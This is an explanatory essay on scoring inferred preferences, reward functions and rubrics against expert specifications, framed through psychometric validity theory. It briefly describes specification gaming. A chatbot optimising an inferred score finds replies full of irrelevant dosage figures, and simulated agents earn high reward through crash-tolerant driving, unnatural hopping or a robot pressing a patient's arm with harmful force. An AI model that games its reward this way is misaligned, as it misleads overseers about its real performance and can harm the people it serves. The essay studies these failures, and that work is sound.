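# Using Expert Specifications as Ground Truth for Inferred Preferences

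## How preferences are inferred and scored against an expert's specification

Preference inference means using what a person or group does, chooses or says to estimate what they want. Economists use it to estimate consumers' tastes from their purchases. Engineers use it because they can rarely write out in advance everything that people want from a robot or a chatbot. The result is a set of weights, a checklist for grading answers, or a formula that gives each possible outcome a number. To check whether the result is right, researchers often measure how closely it agrees with a specification of the same kind written by an expert.

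The *target preference* is what a person or group wants in a given kind of case. An *expert specification* is an expert's written record of that preference. An *inferred specification* is the version that a method derives from evidence. A *match score* is any number that measures how close the inferred specification comes to the expert's.

### Reward functions and weights

A reward function takes an outcome, such as a robot's path or a chatbot's reply, and returns a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its common linear form:

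R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ (phi) lists the features of the outcome as numbers, and w lists how much weight each feature gets.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how much acetaminophen is safe to take, and an expert scores replies from 0 to 10 on accuracy, safety and brevity, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Reply A is precise but long, and it leaves out a warning about alcohol. It gets 9, 6 and 4. Reply B is looser on the pharmacology but short and careful, and gets 7, 9 and 8. Then:

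R(A) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.1

R(B) = 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.8

Reply B wins by 0.7. The weights determine how features trade off, so one point of accuracy counts as much as two and a half points of brevity. The main limitation of the linear form is that strength on one feature can always make up for weakness on another. A perfectly accurate, perfectly brief but dangerous reply (10, 0, 10) would score 7.0, almost the same as reply A.

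### Three routes to an inferred specification

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are records of someone performing a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behavior that earns a high reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the inverse problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and describe a later version based on maximum entropy. The program starts with a guessed weight for each feature, computes how someone with those weights would probably act, and adds up the features that such behavior would collect. If the demonstrator collected more of some feature, the program raises that feature's weight, and it repeats the cycle until the totals agree. The method requires an assumption about how preferences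 lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the three usual ones: people act optimally, they take better actions with exponentially higher probability, or they maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips.

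Choices between pairs are often easier to collect, because a person who could not write an ideal reply can still pick the better of two. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard link between such choices and rewards, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(B chosen over A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

For the two medical replies, B's lead of 0.7 in reward gives a probability of 0.67 that the person picks B. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With a linear reward, this is a logistic regression on the differences between the replies' features, here −2, +3 and +4. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, adding 100 to every reward would not change any prediction. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes the same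 point and a more serious one, that real preferences may not have the structure the model assumes.

The newest method has a language model write a rubric, a list of items that an answer passes or fails, sometimes with points for each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement. For the acetaminophen question, an item might require the correct dose for a patient of 50 kg. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write 7 to 20 items per question from a reference answer and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In one version, they turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 and scored a reply by the share of the total weight it earned. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses no human preference labels. It samples several rubrics, keeps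 the one that best separates a set of sample replies, adds items for requirements that rubric missed and removes poor ones. A method like this infers preferences from the question, the sample replies and whatever the model learned in training, without anyone having expressed a preference about the case at hand.

### What the expert writes down

In robotics, an expert specification is usually code. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a freeway, where the designer might award +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that does the opposite. They note that this rule covers only part of a good merge because it ignores the distance to the cars in front and behind. Longer programs combine several terms. One program in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), for a robot hand that turns an object, adds 0.5 times a reward for rotation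 to 0.3 times a reward for keeping the fingertips close, and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. A language model wrote that program. *Eureka* compares such programs with reward functions written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

Where everyone has already agreed on the features, the expert need only supply numbers, like the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the medical example.

For open-ended questions in medicine, law or finance, the expert specification is usually a rubric, and the conventions vary a good deal:

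- Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 professionals in law and finance. For each question they wrote 10 to 30 items and gave each a weight from −10 to +10. Negative weights mark faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that has no bearing on the question.
- *ClinConsensus* (2026) pairs each medical case with 30 items of equal weight. The paper concedes that equal weights cannot reflect how much worse some clinical errors are than others.
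- *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), also medical, subtracts penalties from points earned, divides by the points available and sets any negative result to zero. An answer that earns 9 of 12 points and incurs penalties worth 4 would score 5/12, or 0.42.

A rubric with points is close to a linear reward function whose features are all 0 or 1. The three forms therefore have much in common mathematically and can be scored in similar ways.

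### How researchers score the match

Suppose a method infers weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the medical replies, where the expert wrote 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The inferred weights give reply A a score of 7.9 and reply B a score of 7.5, so a chatbot that followed them would send reply A. Suppose also that the patient sees both replies and picks B, and that this choice was not in the data the method used. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures that researchers in human-robot interaction use and sorts them into three families. The table applies them to this case, with w for the expert's weights and w′ for the inferred ones.

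| Family | Measure | Formula | Value here | Needs a known target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Cosine | (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖) | 0.95 | Yes |
| Parameters | Mean squared error | average of (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)² | 0.02 | Yes |
| Behavior | Relative reward | reward of the reply sent / reward of the best reply, both by w | 7.1 / 7.8 = 0.91 | Yes |
| Behavior | Regret | reward of the best reply − reward of the reply sent, both by w | 0.7 | Yes |
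| Prediction | Accuracy | correct predictions / unseen choices | 0 of 1 | No |
| Prediction | Log-likelihood | log of the probability given to the actual choice | ln 0.40 = −0.91 | No |

Cosine measures the angle between two lists of weights and ignores their overall size. Weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 have a cosine of exactly 1 with the expert's, yet their squared error is about six times that of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of replies, so cosine is usually the more sensible measure. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on fitting image generators to individual taste, reports cosines from 0.87 to 0.99 for five synthetic users but describes exact recovery of the weights as challenging.

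A generated rubric can be scored by how much its items overlap with the expert's, just as inferred parameters can be scored by how close they are to the expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's items that the generated rubric covers, precision is the share of generated items that match one of the expert's, and F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). If an expert wrote four items, a model wrote five, and three of them pair off, recall is 0.75, precision 0.60 and F1 0.67. Deciding whether two items match takes judgment. *RubricRAG* (2026) scores overlap in wording and also uses a language model to judge overlap in meaning. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) describes both item matching and a second method, in which researchers grade the same set of replies with each rubric and correlate the scores.

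Behavioral measures evaluate what happens when someone acts on the inferred specification. Arora and Doshi recommend a measure of this kind called inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward function. Such a score is specific to the situation in which it was measured. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's example, a robot's relative reward for carrying dishes through one kitchen gives no direct information about how it would do in another. Behavioral measures also do not always agree with other families of measures. Ma and colleagues found generated reward programs that correlated only weakly with the experts' programs but outperformed them.

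Prediction measures suit studies of real people, whose true weights nobody knows. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked 450 people to judge moral dilemmas and 449 to choose between films, 20 choices each. They fitted a model to all but one of a person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every choice. Compared with a random restriction of the same size, restricting the model to ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth in films, raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Some participants could also confirm or delete inferred statements about their tastes. On films, this did not improve accuracy, though participants preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves. Accuracy also depends on which choices the researchers hold back, which is why Wilde and Alonso-Mora call all prediction measures indirect.

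The measures a study can use depend largely on whether it has a known target. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports prediction accuracy on data from real users. It uses its cosine comparison only for synthetic users, whose preferences the researchers set themselves. Researchers who want a parameter or behavior score for real people have no known preferences to compare against, so they use the expert specification instead. The arithmetic in the table stays the same, but the regret of 0.7 is then a loss by the expert's weights. It is the patient's loss only if those weights reflect what the patient wants.

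### Copying behavior and learning what someone wants

How much this substitution matters depends on why the preferences are being inferred. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation learning, which aims to reproduce an expert's behavior, from preference elicitation, which aims to find out what someone wants. For imitation, the inferred preferences can differ from the person's real ones as long as they help the machine act as the expert does, but elicitation has to recover the real ones.

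A model can reproduce a person's behavior without recovering their true reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. Arora and Doshi give the extreme case, in which the reward is zero everywhere, so all actions are equally good and any demonstration counts as optimal. In a subtler case from Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The model then reproduces the observed behavior perfectly, but this reward generally differs from the true one. The difference doesn't affect imitation while conditions stay the same, but when they change, reward functions that were indistinguishable can lead to different actions. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, the version trained to imitate failed completely, while a version trained on a reward function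 built to carry over to new conditions learned to crawl.

Someone who only wants to copy a demonstrator's behavior can score the copy directly, for instance by the percentage of demonstrated actions it reproduces, which Arora and Doshi list as a separate measure. This requires a demonstrator worth copying, but no statement of what the demonstrator wanted. Scoring elicitation does require a statement of what people want, and that statement can be wrong. If the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 express what a physician thinks patients ought to value, but patients care more about safety, a method that recovers those weights exactly will have a cosine of 1 and still misrepresent what patients value.

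## What a high match score is supposed to prove

Researchers often call the specification they score against the "ground truth". The phrase can mean three different things, and the same score can be sound evidence for one and worthless for another.

### Three meanings of ground truth

Sometimes researchers make up the ground truth. They give a simulated user weights such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, generate its choices from those weights, and check whether a method recovers them. These weights can't be wrong, because they define the simulated user's preferences rather than estimate a real person's.

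In other studies, the expert specification is either a record of what a particular expert wants or a standard that others ought to follow, such as a rubric for how a chatbot should answer patients. A record can be wrong about what the expert wants. But an expert can describe their own wishes perfectly and still write a poor standard.

Suppose a physician wants a chatbot for her own use on the ward. She already knows the safety warnings, so when she compares answers about acetaminophen she gives accuracy a weight of 0.3, safety 0.1 and brevity 0.6. A method infers exactly those weights from her choices, for a cosine of 1. These weights favor the accurate, brief but dangerous reply (10, 0, 10), which scores 9.0 against 7.8 for reply B. This is the right result for her. But if the hospital then uses the same weights for a chatbot that answers patients, the patients get a reply with no warnings.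 The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have given reply B the higher score.

The cosine is 1 throughout. This is good evidence about what the physician wants, but no evidence about what patients should get. If she had been a simulated user, it would show only that the method can recover weights from choices that follow the assumed formula.

### Validity in psychological testing

Psychologists have faced this problem since at least the Second World War, because they also check one measure against another, called the criterion, and have to hope that the criterion is right. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a score. It differs from reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is when repeated. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

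During World War II, the US Army Air Forces used tests to select pilots, navigators and bombardiers. Thorndike's report *Problems and Techniques* (1947) described how the Air Forces' psychologists chose criteria for those tests, and he based his textbook *Personnel selection; test and measurement techniques* (1949) on it. The ultimate criterion is the final goal of selection, which for a bombardier might be hitting the target in combat. The immediate criterion is the first measure available, such as whether a trainee pilot passes primary flight training. Ratings by superior officers fall in between. Ultimate criteria are almost never available, and people have to choose them "on rational grounds" because there is no higher standard to check them against.

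Thorndike warned that a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school well but be useless for finding good combat gunners. This can happen when the criterion contains stable differences unrelated to the goal. He considered random error less harmful, because it only weakens correlations and a larger sample can make up for it.

A method that recovers only an expert's own taste can get the same match score as one that perfectly recovers what patients value. Let T be how much patients value each reply, and let the expert's score be E = T + B, where B is a stable taste of the expert's that is unrelated to T and varies just as much. A method that picks up only B has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with E and 0 with T. If B is instead random error that varies as much as T, a method that recovers T perfectly also has a correlation of 0.71 with E.

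The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) recounts a real case of this kind from the wartime program. The Army sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their test scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9 percent of those in the highest. The Navy later asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name men they would and would not want to fly with. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these combat measures to any marked degree, and the Army's combat studies reached the same conclusion. This may be partly an artifact, because pilots who reached combat had already passed selection and training, which narrows the range of ability and weakens any correlation. The opinions of fellow pilots are not an ultimate criterion either. Even so, a test that predicted success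 in training very well had shown almost no value for predicting performance in combat, which was what mattered. In Thorndike's terms, a physician's rubric is at best an intermediate criterion for what patients want.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the term "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, for which no criterion is good enough. Anyone who insists on checking each criterion against a better one faces "infinite frustration". They imagine a psychologist who checks a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting the dots in a figure, which the test looks for, may be just as good a sample of rigidity. Unless someone has already shown that the psychiatrist's ratings are excellent, the test and the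 ratings are two pieces of evidence about the same thing.

Their alternative is to look for a pattern of correlations. A test of anxiety, for example, should correlate with sweaty palms after bad news and with other people's ratings of tenseness, but not with social class. If an expected correlation is missing, that alone can't show whether the fault lies in one measure, the other, or the idea of the construct.

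A target preference is a construct in this sense. The expert specification and the inferred specification are both evidence about it, and a poor match between them does not show which one is wrong. A match can also be too good. Cronbach and Meehl would suspect an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because intelligence and age are different things. Similarly, a perfect match between a physician's rubric and an inferred account of patients' wishes is suspicious if there is reason to think patients and physicians want different things.

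Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combined these ideas into one theory. He treats validity as a property of a score's meaning and the actions based on it, so the same test can support one conclusion and not another, as in the simple case of the physician's weights. For him, evidence about validity also includes the consequences of using a score, especially harm caused by a flaw in the measurement.

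Messick names two main flaws in a measure: it may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or too broad and pick up something else. When the measure is the criterion, these flaws are called *criterion deficiency* and *criterion contamination*. The freeway-merging reward that ignores the distance to other cars is deficient. A medical rubric that gives points for the hospital's house style is contaminated, at least as a record of what patients want.

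Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, objected that the literature explained how to collect evidence but gave less help in deciding which evidence a particular case needs. He proposed basing that decision on the interpretation being validated. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarizes his later version as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to similar tasks, to the real world, and finally to a decision. Applied to a match score, this means writing down every step between the number and the claim that the inferred preferences are right.

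In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue instead that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. In their earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, they say a test is valid if the sentence "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. On this view, evidence may help people find out whether a test is valid, but the test's validity does not depend on that evidence.

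This definition gives a useful test for inferred preferences, which is whether the output would have been different if the person had wanted something else. A method fitted to a patient's own choices can pass this test, but a language model that writes a rubric from the patient's question alone cannot, because another patient with different wishes could ask the same question and get the same rubric. That rubric might suit most patients and match a physician's rubric item for item, but by this definition it does not measure what the patient wants.

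The two views differ most when someone has no settled preference. Messick could still ask whether the score supports some limited use, such as choosing a default reply. Borsboom and colleagues would say there is nothing to measure. A defense of a match score needs both their definition of what has to be true and Messick and Kane's account of how someone might find out and whether it would be reasonable to act on the result.

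### From a match to a correct inference

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out part of the argument behind match scores. It identifies three assumptions in how companies train chatbots on people's choices between replies: that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers had already challenged the third assumption, so the paper concentrates on the first two.

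Scoring against an expert requires more, because it involves two specifications and a comparison between them. To get from "the inferred specification closely matches the expert's" to "the inferred specification is right about what people want, and it is safe to act on", one needs six premises:

1. *Existence*: there was a preference to record. This is false if the physician had no view on how to trade accuracy against brevity until someone handed her a form, and would have written different numbers a week later.
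2. *Record*: the expert specification captures that preference. Perhaps she would never accept a dangerous reply, but the form allowed only weights that add up, so a dangerous reply can still earn 7.0.
3. *Independence*: the expert specification and the inferred one do not share errors. If the physician and the language model both relied on the same outdated guideline, both would ask for the wrong maximum dose, and the comparison would count their shared mistake as agreement.
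4. *Representativeness*: this expert stands for the relevant people. The physician's weights might be an accurate record of her own view and of nobody else's.
5. *Measure*: a close match means similar behavior. In the medical example, inferred weights with a cosine of 0.95 still selected the wrong reply.
6. *Transfer*: the result holds in new cases and under optimization, which means searching for whatever scores highest. The two specifications might agree on every reply in the study. A chatbot trained to maximize the inferred score could then find a new kind of reply, full of confident and irrelevant dosage figures, that scores very well on the inferred specification and badly on the expert's.

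These premises affect the score differently when they fail. If the physician had no real preference, or filled in the form carelessly, her weights would be partly random, and a method that worked from separate evidence would probably match them poorly. A high score from separate evidence therefore gives some support to the existence and record premises. If independence fails, that support is lost, and the score tends to rise. A comparison with one physician's weights can't test representativeness because it contains no information about anyone else. It also can't test transfer if the study included only familiar cases.

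The argument also requires all six premises to be true. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 53 percent. The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, but the match score would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

Which premises matter depends on what "ground truth" means. With a simulated user, the researchers write the preference weights themselves, so they know that the preferences exist and are recorded correctly, but any claim about real people then depends heavily on whether the simulation resembles them. With the physician's own chatbot, the physician is the user, so the specification doesn't need to represent anyone else. For a standard of patient care, the expert's wishes must resemble those of patients, and the expert must also know what is good for patients or have some right to decide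 for them.

### Why build a model if the expert is right?

John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reviewed methods for finding the weights in the same linear formula that reward functions use. Researchers could ask people for their weights directly, for example by having them divide 100 points among the features, or have them rate whole options and infer the weights by regression. Many studies then judged both sets of weights by how well they predicted people's overall ratings. John and Edwards pointed out that if overall ratings are a valid criterion, nobody needs a model, because the ratings already put the options in order, and if they are not valid, it is unclear what predicting them proves.

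The same dilemma applies to an expert specification. If the physician's rubric is right, the hospital can use it and skip the inference. One practical answer is that experts are expensive. *PRBench* needed 182 professionals to write its rubrics, and a method that does well where rubrics exist might be useful where nobody has written one. This answer relies on the transfer premise, and it doesn't help anyone who claims a method improves on the expert.

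John and Edwards replied that overall judgments are fallible. Even trained experts do badly when they have to combine several pieces of information at once. A regression removes some of the inconsistency from their ratings, and asking experts for weights directly means they don't have to combine the information themselves.

The reply works for random error. Suppose the physician rates 60 medical replies, and each rating equals its true value plus an independent random error with a variance of 1. A regression that fits three weights to these ratings will predict the 60 true values with an average squared error of 3/60, or 0.05, which makes it much more accurate than her ratings, whose average squared error is 1. But suppose she also consistently gives safety a weight of 0.1 when on reflection she would want 0.3. The regression will then recover 0.1, and more ratings will make that estimate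 more precise without moving it closer to 0.3.

Once researchers accept that a physician's ratings are fallible, they can't use them to settle a disagreement between her and the model. When the two rank replies differently, the model may have made an error or corrected one of hers.

John and Edwards therefore looked for criteria other than ratings. Their best example is a 1971 field study by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford, who followed job seekers until they took a job. The table compares the weights people stated with the weights inferred from their ratings of job descriptions.

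| Job seekers | Weights | Mean correlation with overall ratings | Job taken was the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Stated | 0.62 | 10 of 15 |
| Experienced | Inferred | 0.80 | 7 of 15 |
| Inexperienced | Stated | 0.67 | 8 of 15 |
| Inexperienced | Inferred | 0.41 | 2 of 15 |

For experienced job seekers, the inferred weights match their ratings more closely, but the stated weights more often pick out the job they took. This supports the claim that agreement with overall ratings is a poor way to choose between methods, especially since regression weights have a built-in advantage when researchers test them on ratings like those they came from. The support is weak, because the reversal rests on three people and the job someone took depended on who made an offer as well as on what the person wanted. Some jobs were gone before the candidates could get an interview. John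 and Edwards also concede that taking a job is partly another overall judgment. They give it more weight because people had to live with the result, but people can also make mistakes when they choose a job.

Their other criteria avoid that problem by testing something other than preferences. In a 1967 study by Oskamp, clinicians and graduate students judged from personality test profiles whether patients were in the hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. Their stated weights were close to weights calculated from the actual diagnoses. Because a diagnosis is a fact about a patient, this shows that people can know what matters for a prediction, but not that they can report what they want. In a 1978 experiment by Schmitt, people predicted students' grades from test scores, and feedback from the experimenter defined the correct weights. Their stated weights did as well as those inferred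 from their predictions, but the experimenter had again stipulated the target.

The fallibility reply is therefore right about overall judgments, but it doesn't give researchers a clearly better criterion. John and Edwards acknowledge this difficulty. A probability estimate can be checked against how often the event happens, but researchers had traditionally assumed that there was no similar check for values.

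Cronbach and Meehl offer a better solution, which they call the "bootstraps" effect. A fallible criterion can be good enough to establish a measure that people later trust more than the criterion. People first judged temperature by touch, and early thermometers seemed plausible because they roughly agreed with touch. Later, people trusted the thermometer over their hands. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' judgments, but by 1955 they would take a high score seriously even if three teachers called the child stupid.

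But people came to trust the thermometer for reasons other than its agreement with touch. Different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. An inferred specification would need comparable evidence to overrule an expert. For example, it might predict better than the expert's rubric which replies patients understand and choose again, and methods that use different data might arrive at similar weights. A match score can't supply this evidence, because an exact copy of the expert's specification, including its mistakes, would get the highest possible score.

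## Whether experts can write down what they prefer

Tkachenko and colleagues call expert-written rubrics "the gold standard", which is accurate only if the existence and record premises both hold. The evidence on whether specifications capture preferences is more direct, and it is mostly unfavorable for reward functions and mixed for rubrics.

### What an omission does to the score

When a criterion is deficient, a correct inference can get a lower score than a wrong one. Suppose patients give accuracy, safety and brevity weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A physician tries to record these weights but forgets brevity, and writes 0.625, 0.375 and 0, which keeps accuracy and safety in the right proportion. The table compares three inferred specifications on the two replies about acetaminophen.

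| Inferred weights | Cosine with physician's weights | Cosine with patients' weights | Reply selected | Patients' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | B | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | A | 0.7 |
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | A | 0.7 |

The perfect inference gets the lowest match score, and the one that repeats the physician's omission gets the highest. Measuring regret instead still ranks the perfect inference last. Under the physician's weights, reply A scores 7.88 and reply B scores 7.75, so the perfect inference, which picks reply B, has a regret of 0.13, and the other two have none.

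If the expert forgets one feature and keeps the others in proportion, the cosine of a perfect inference is

√(1 − wⱼ² / ‖w‖²)

where wⱼ is the true weight of the forgotten feature. This gives 0.95 for brevity, 0.87 for safety and 0.58 for accuracy. More data from patients would only bring a sound method closer to 0.95.

### Reward functions written by hand

Researchers had good reasons to doubt hand-written rewards well before language models began writing reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could estimate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed received the higher total.

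Knox and colleagues also calculated how much crash risk each reward allows. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a toy example in which a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and a crash scores −50. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. This reward therefore favors driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. Knox and colleagues expressed the same break-even point for nine published rewards in kilometers per crash. Even the strictest would favor driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing game, where this comparison is unfair.

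The researchers presumably did not want crashes. But if crashes are penalized heavily early in training, a car can learn never to move, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty light. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a light penalty and raise it as the driving improves. But if designers chose a light penalty to help with training, it does not reflect how bad anyone thinks a crash is. A method that correctly inferred people's attitude to crashes would then be a poor match for the penalty.

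A review of published rewards can't show what each designer meant to write. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by giving everyone the same goal. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to write a reward for a simulated creature on a small grid. The goal was for the creature to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The creature can eat only in one corner and only when it isn't thirsty, it can drink only in another corner, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

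A simple correct reward is 1 whenever the creature is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of the participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the creature. When food and water were in neighboring corners, 83 percent of the final rewards encoded the task correctly, but only 47 percent still did when food and water were in opposite corners.

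The main cause was that 83 percent of participants judged each state separately, whereas the algorithm maximizes the total reward over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the creature does best by staying at the water and drinking, which earns up to 60 points in 200 steps without eating. If it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point at every step. The participant knew exactly what the goal was but failed to write it down as a reward. A method that inferred the goal perfectly, as 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the same order, would have a cosine similarity of only 0.31 with this participant's reward.

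Booth and colleagues also found that participants overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. Each participant tried about four rewards on average. Among 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a form of criterion contamination, because the rewards partly reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn.

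The test for overfitting is easy to fail, because a reward function only has to lose to an earlier attempt under one of the three algorithms. But a separate computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the creature did after training, then changed how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07. The participants worked on one small grid for an hour, and people who design rewards for a living might do better. The driving papers give little reason to expect this. Their designers had much more time, but all eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had worked had used trial and error.

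### Ranking outcomes instead of writing numbers

Someone who can't choose good numbers may still be able to say which of two outcomes is better. Muslimani and colleagues use such judgments to check a written reward. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares an expert's ranking of outcomes with the ranking that the reward implies:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Calculating it doesn't require a "true" reward, and doubling every number in the reward doesn't change it.

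Suppose the driving example has a fourth option, a car that completes 90 percent of its trips and crashes on the rest. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked by reward. Most people would probably rank it below staying parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry creature. They picked the one that led to better training results 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The study shows that a correct ranking helps people choose a reward, but it doesn't show that experts produce correct rankings, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success.

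*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that used a human judge and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, and one of the paper's authors acted as the expert, comparing pairs of landings. Six participants saw the coefficient as they worked, and their rewards produced a landing on the target pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the five who did not see it. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The simulator's built-in reward succeeded every time, so a good reward for this task is possible. But participants found it hard to write one, even after adjusting their weights more than 40 times on average.

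This makes rankings a promising check on written rewards, though rankings can also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could mislead designers if the expert's rankings do not reflect what the expert believes.

Having a language model write the reward doesn't remove the problem either. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), rewards written by models typically far surpass those written by people. But researchers often measure this with a reference reward that comes with the simulator, and that reference can be deficient. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backward did about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference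 reward, although it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but few people would dispute these cases.

### What rubrics leave out

An expert can write a rubric without knowing how a learning algorithm works, which removes one source of error. The expert still has to think of everything that matters and give it the right weight.

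Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert review every item in their finished rubrics for law and finance, and found 93.9 percent agreement that the items were valid. This is good evidence that experts rarely write bad items. The review was a poor test for omissions, because the reviewers were judging only the items already in the rubrics.

*DoGBench* (2026) comes closer to testing for omissions. Software maintainers wrote rubrics for documentation, and a language model wrote its own without seeing theirs. The model's rubrics covered 90.9 percent of the maintainers' 242 criteria, but the maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8 percent of the model's 361. A standard precision score would count the remaining 40 percent as errors. Yet when the experts read the model's rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they had not thought of, so at least some of these apparent errors were the experts'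 omissions. Of 137 criteria missing from the human rubrics, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated.

Some qualities are also hard to write as rubric items. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, rubrics covered 97 percent of the major weaknesses that experts found when they reviewed the resulting papers. The gaps were concentrated in the papers the experts had the most to say about. One expert complained that a paper did not tell a story, which is a real fault but hard to state as a pass-or-fail item. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) raises the same concern about legal judgment and persuasiveness.

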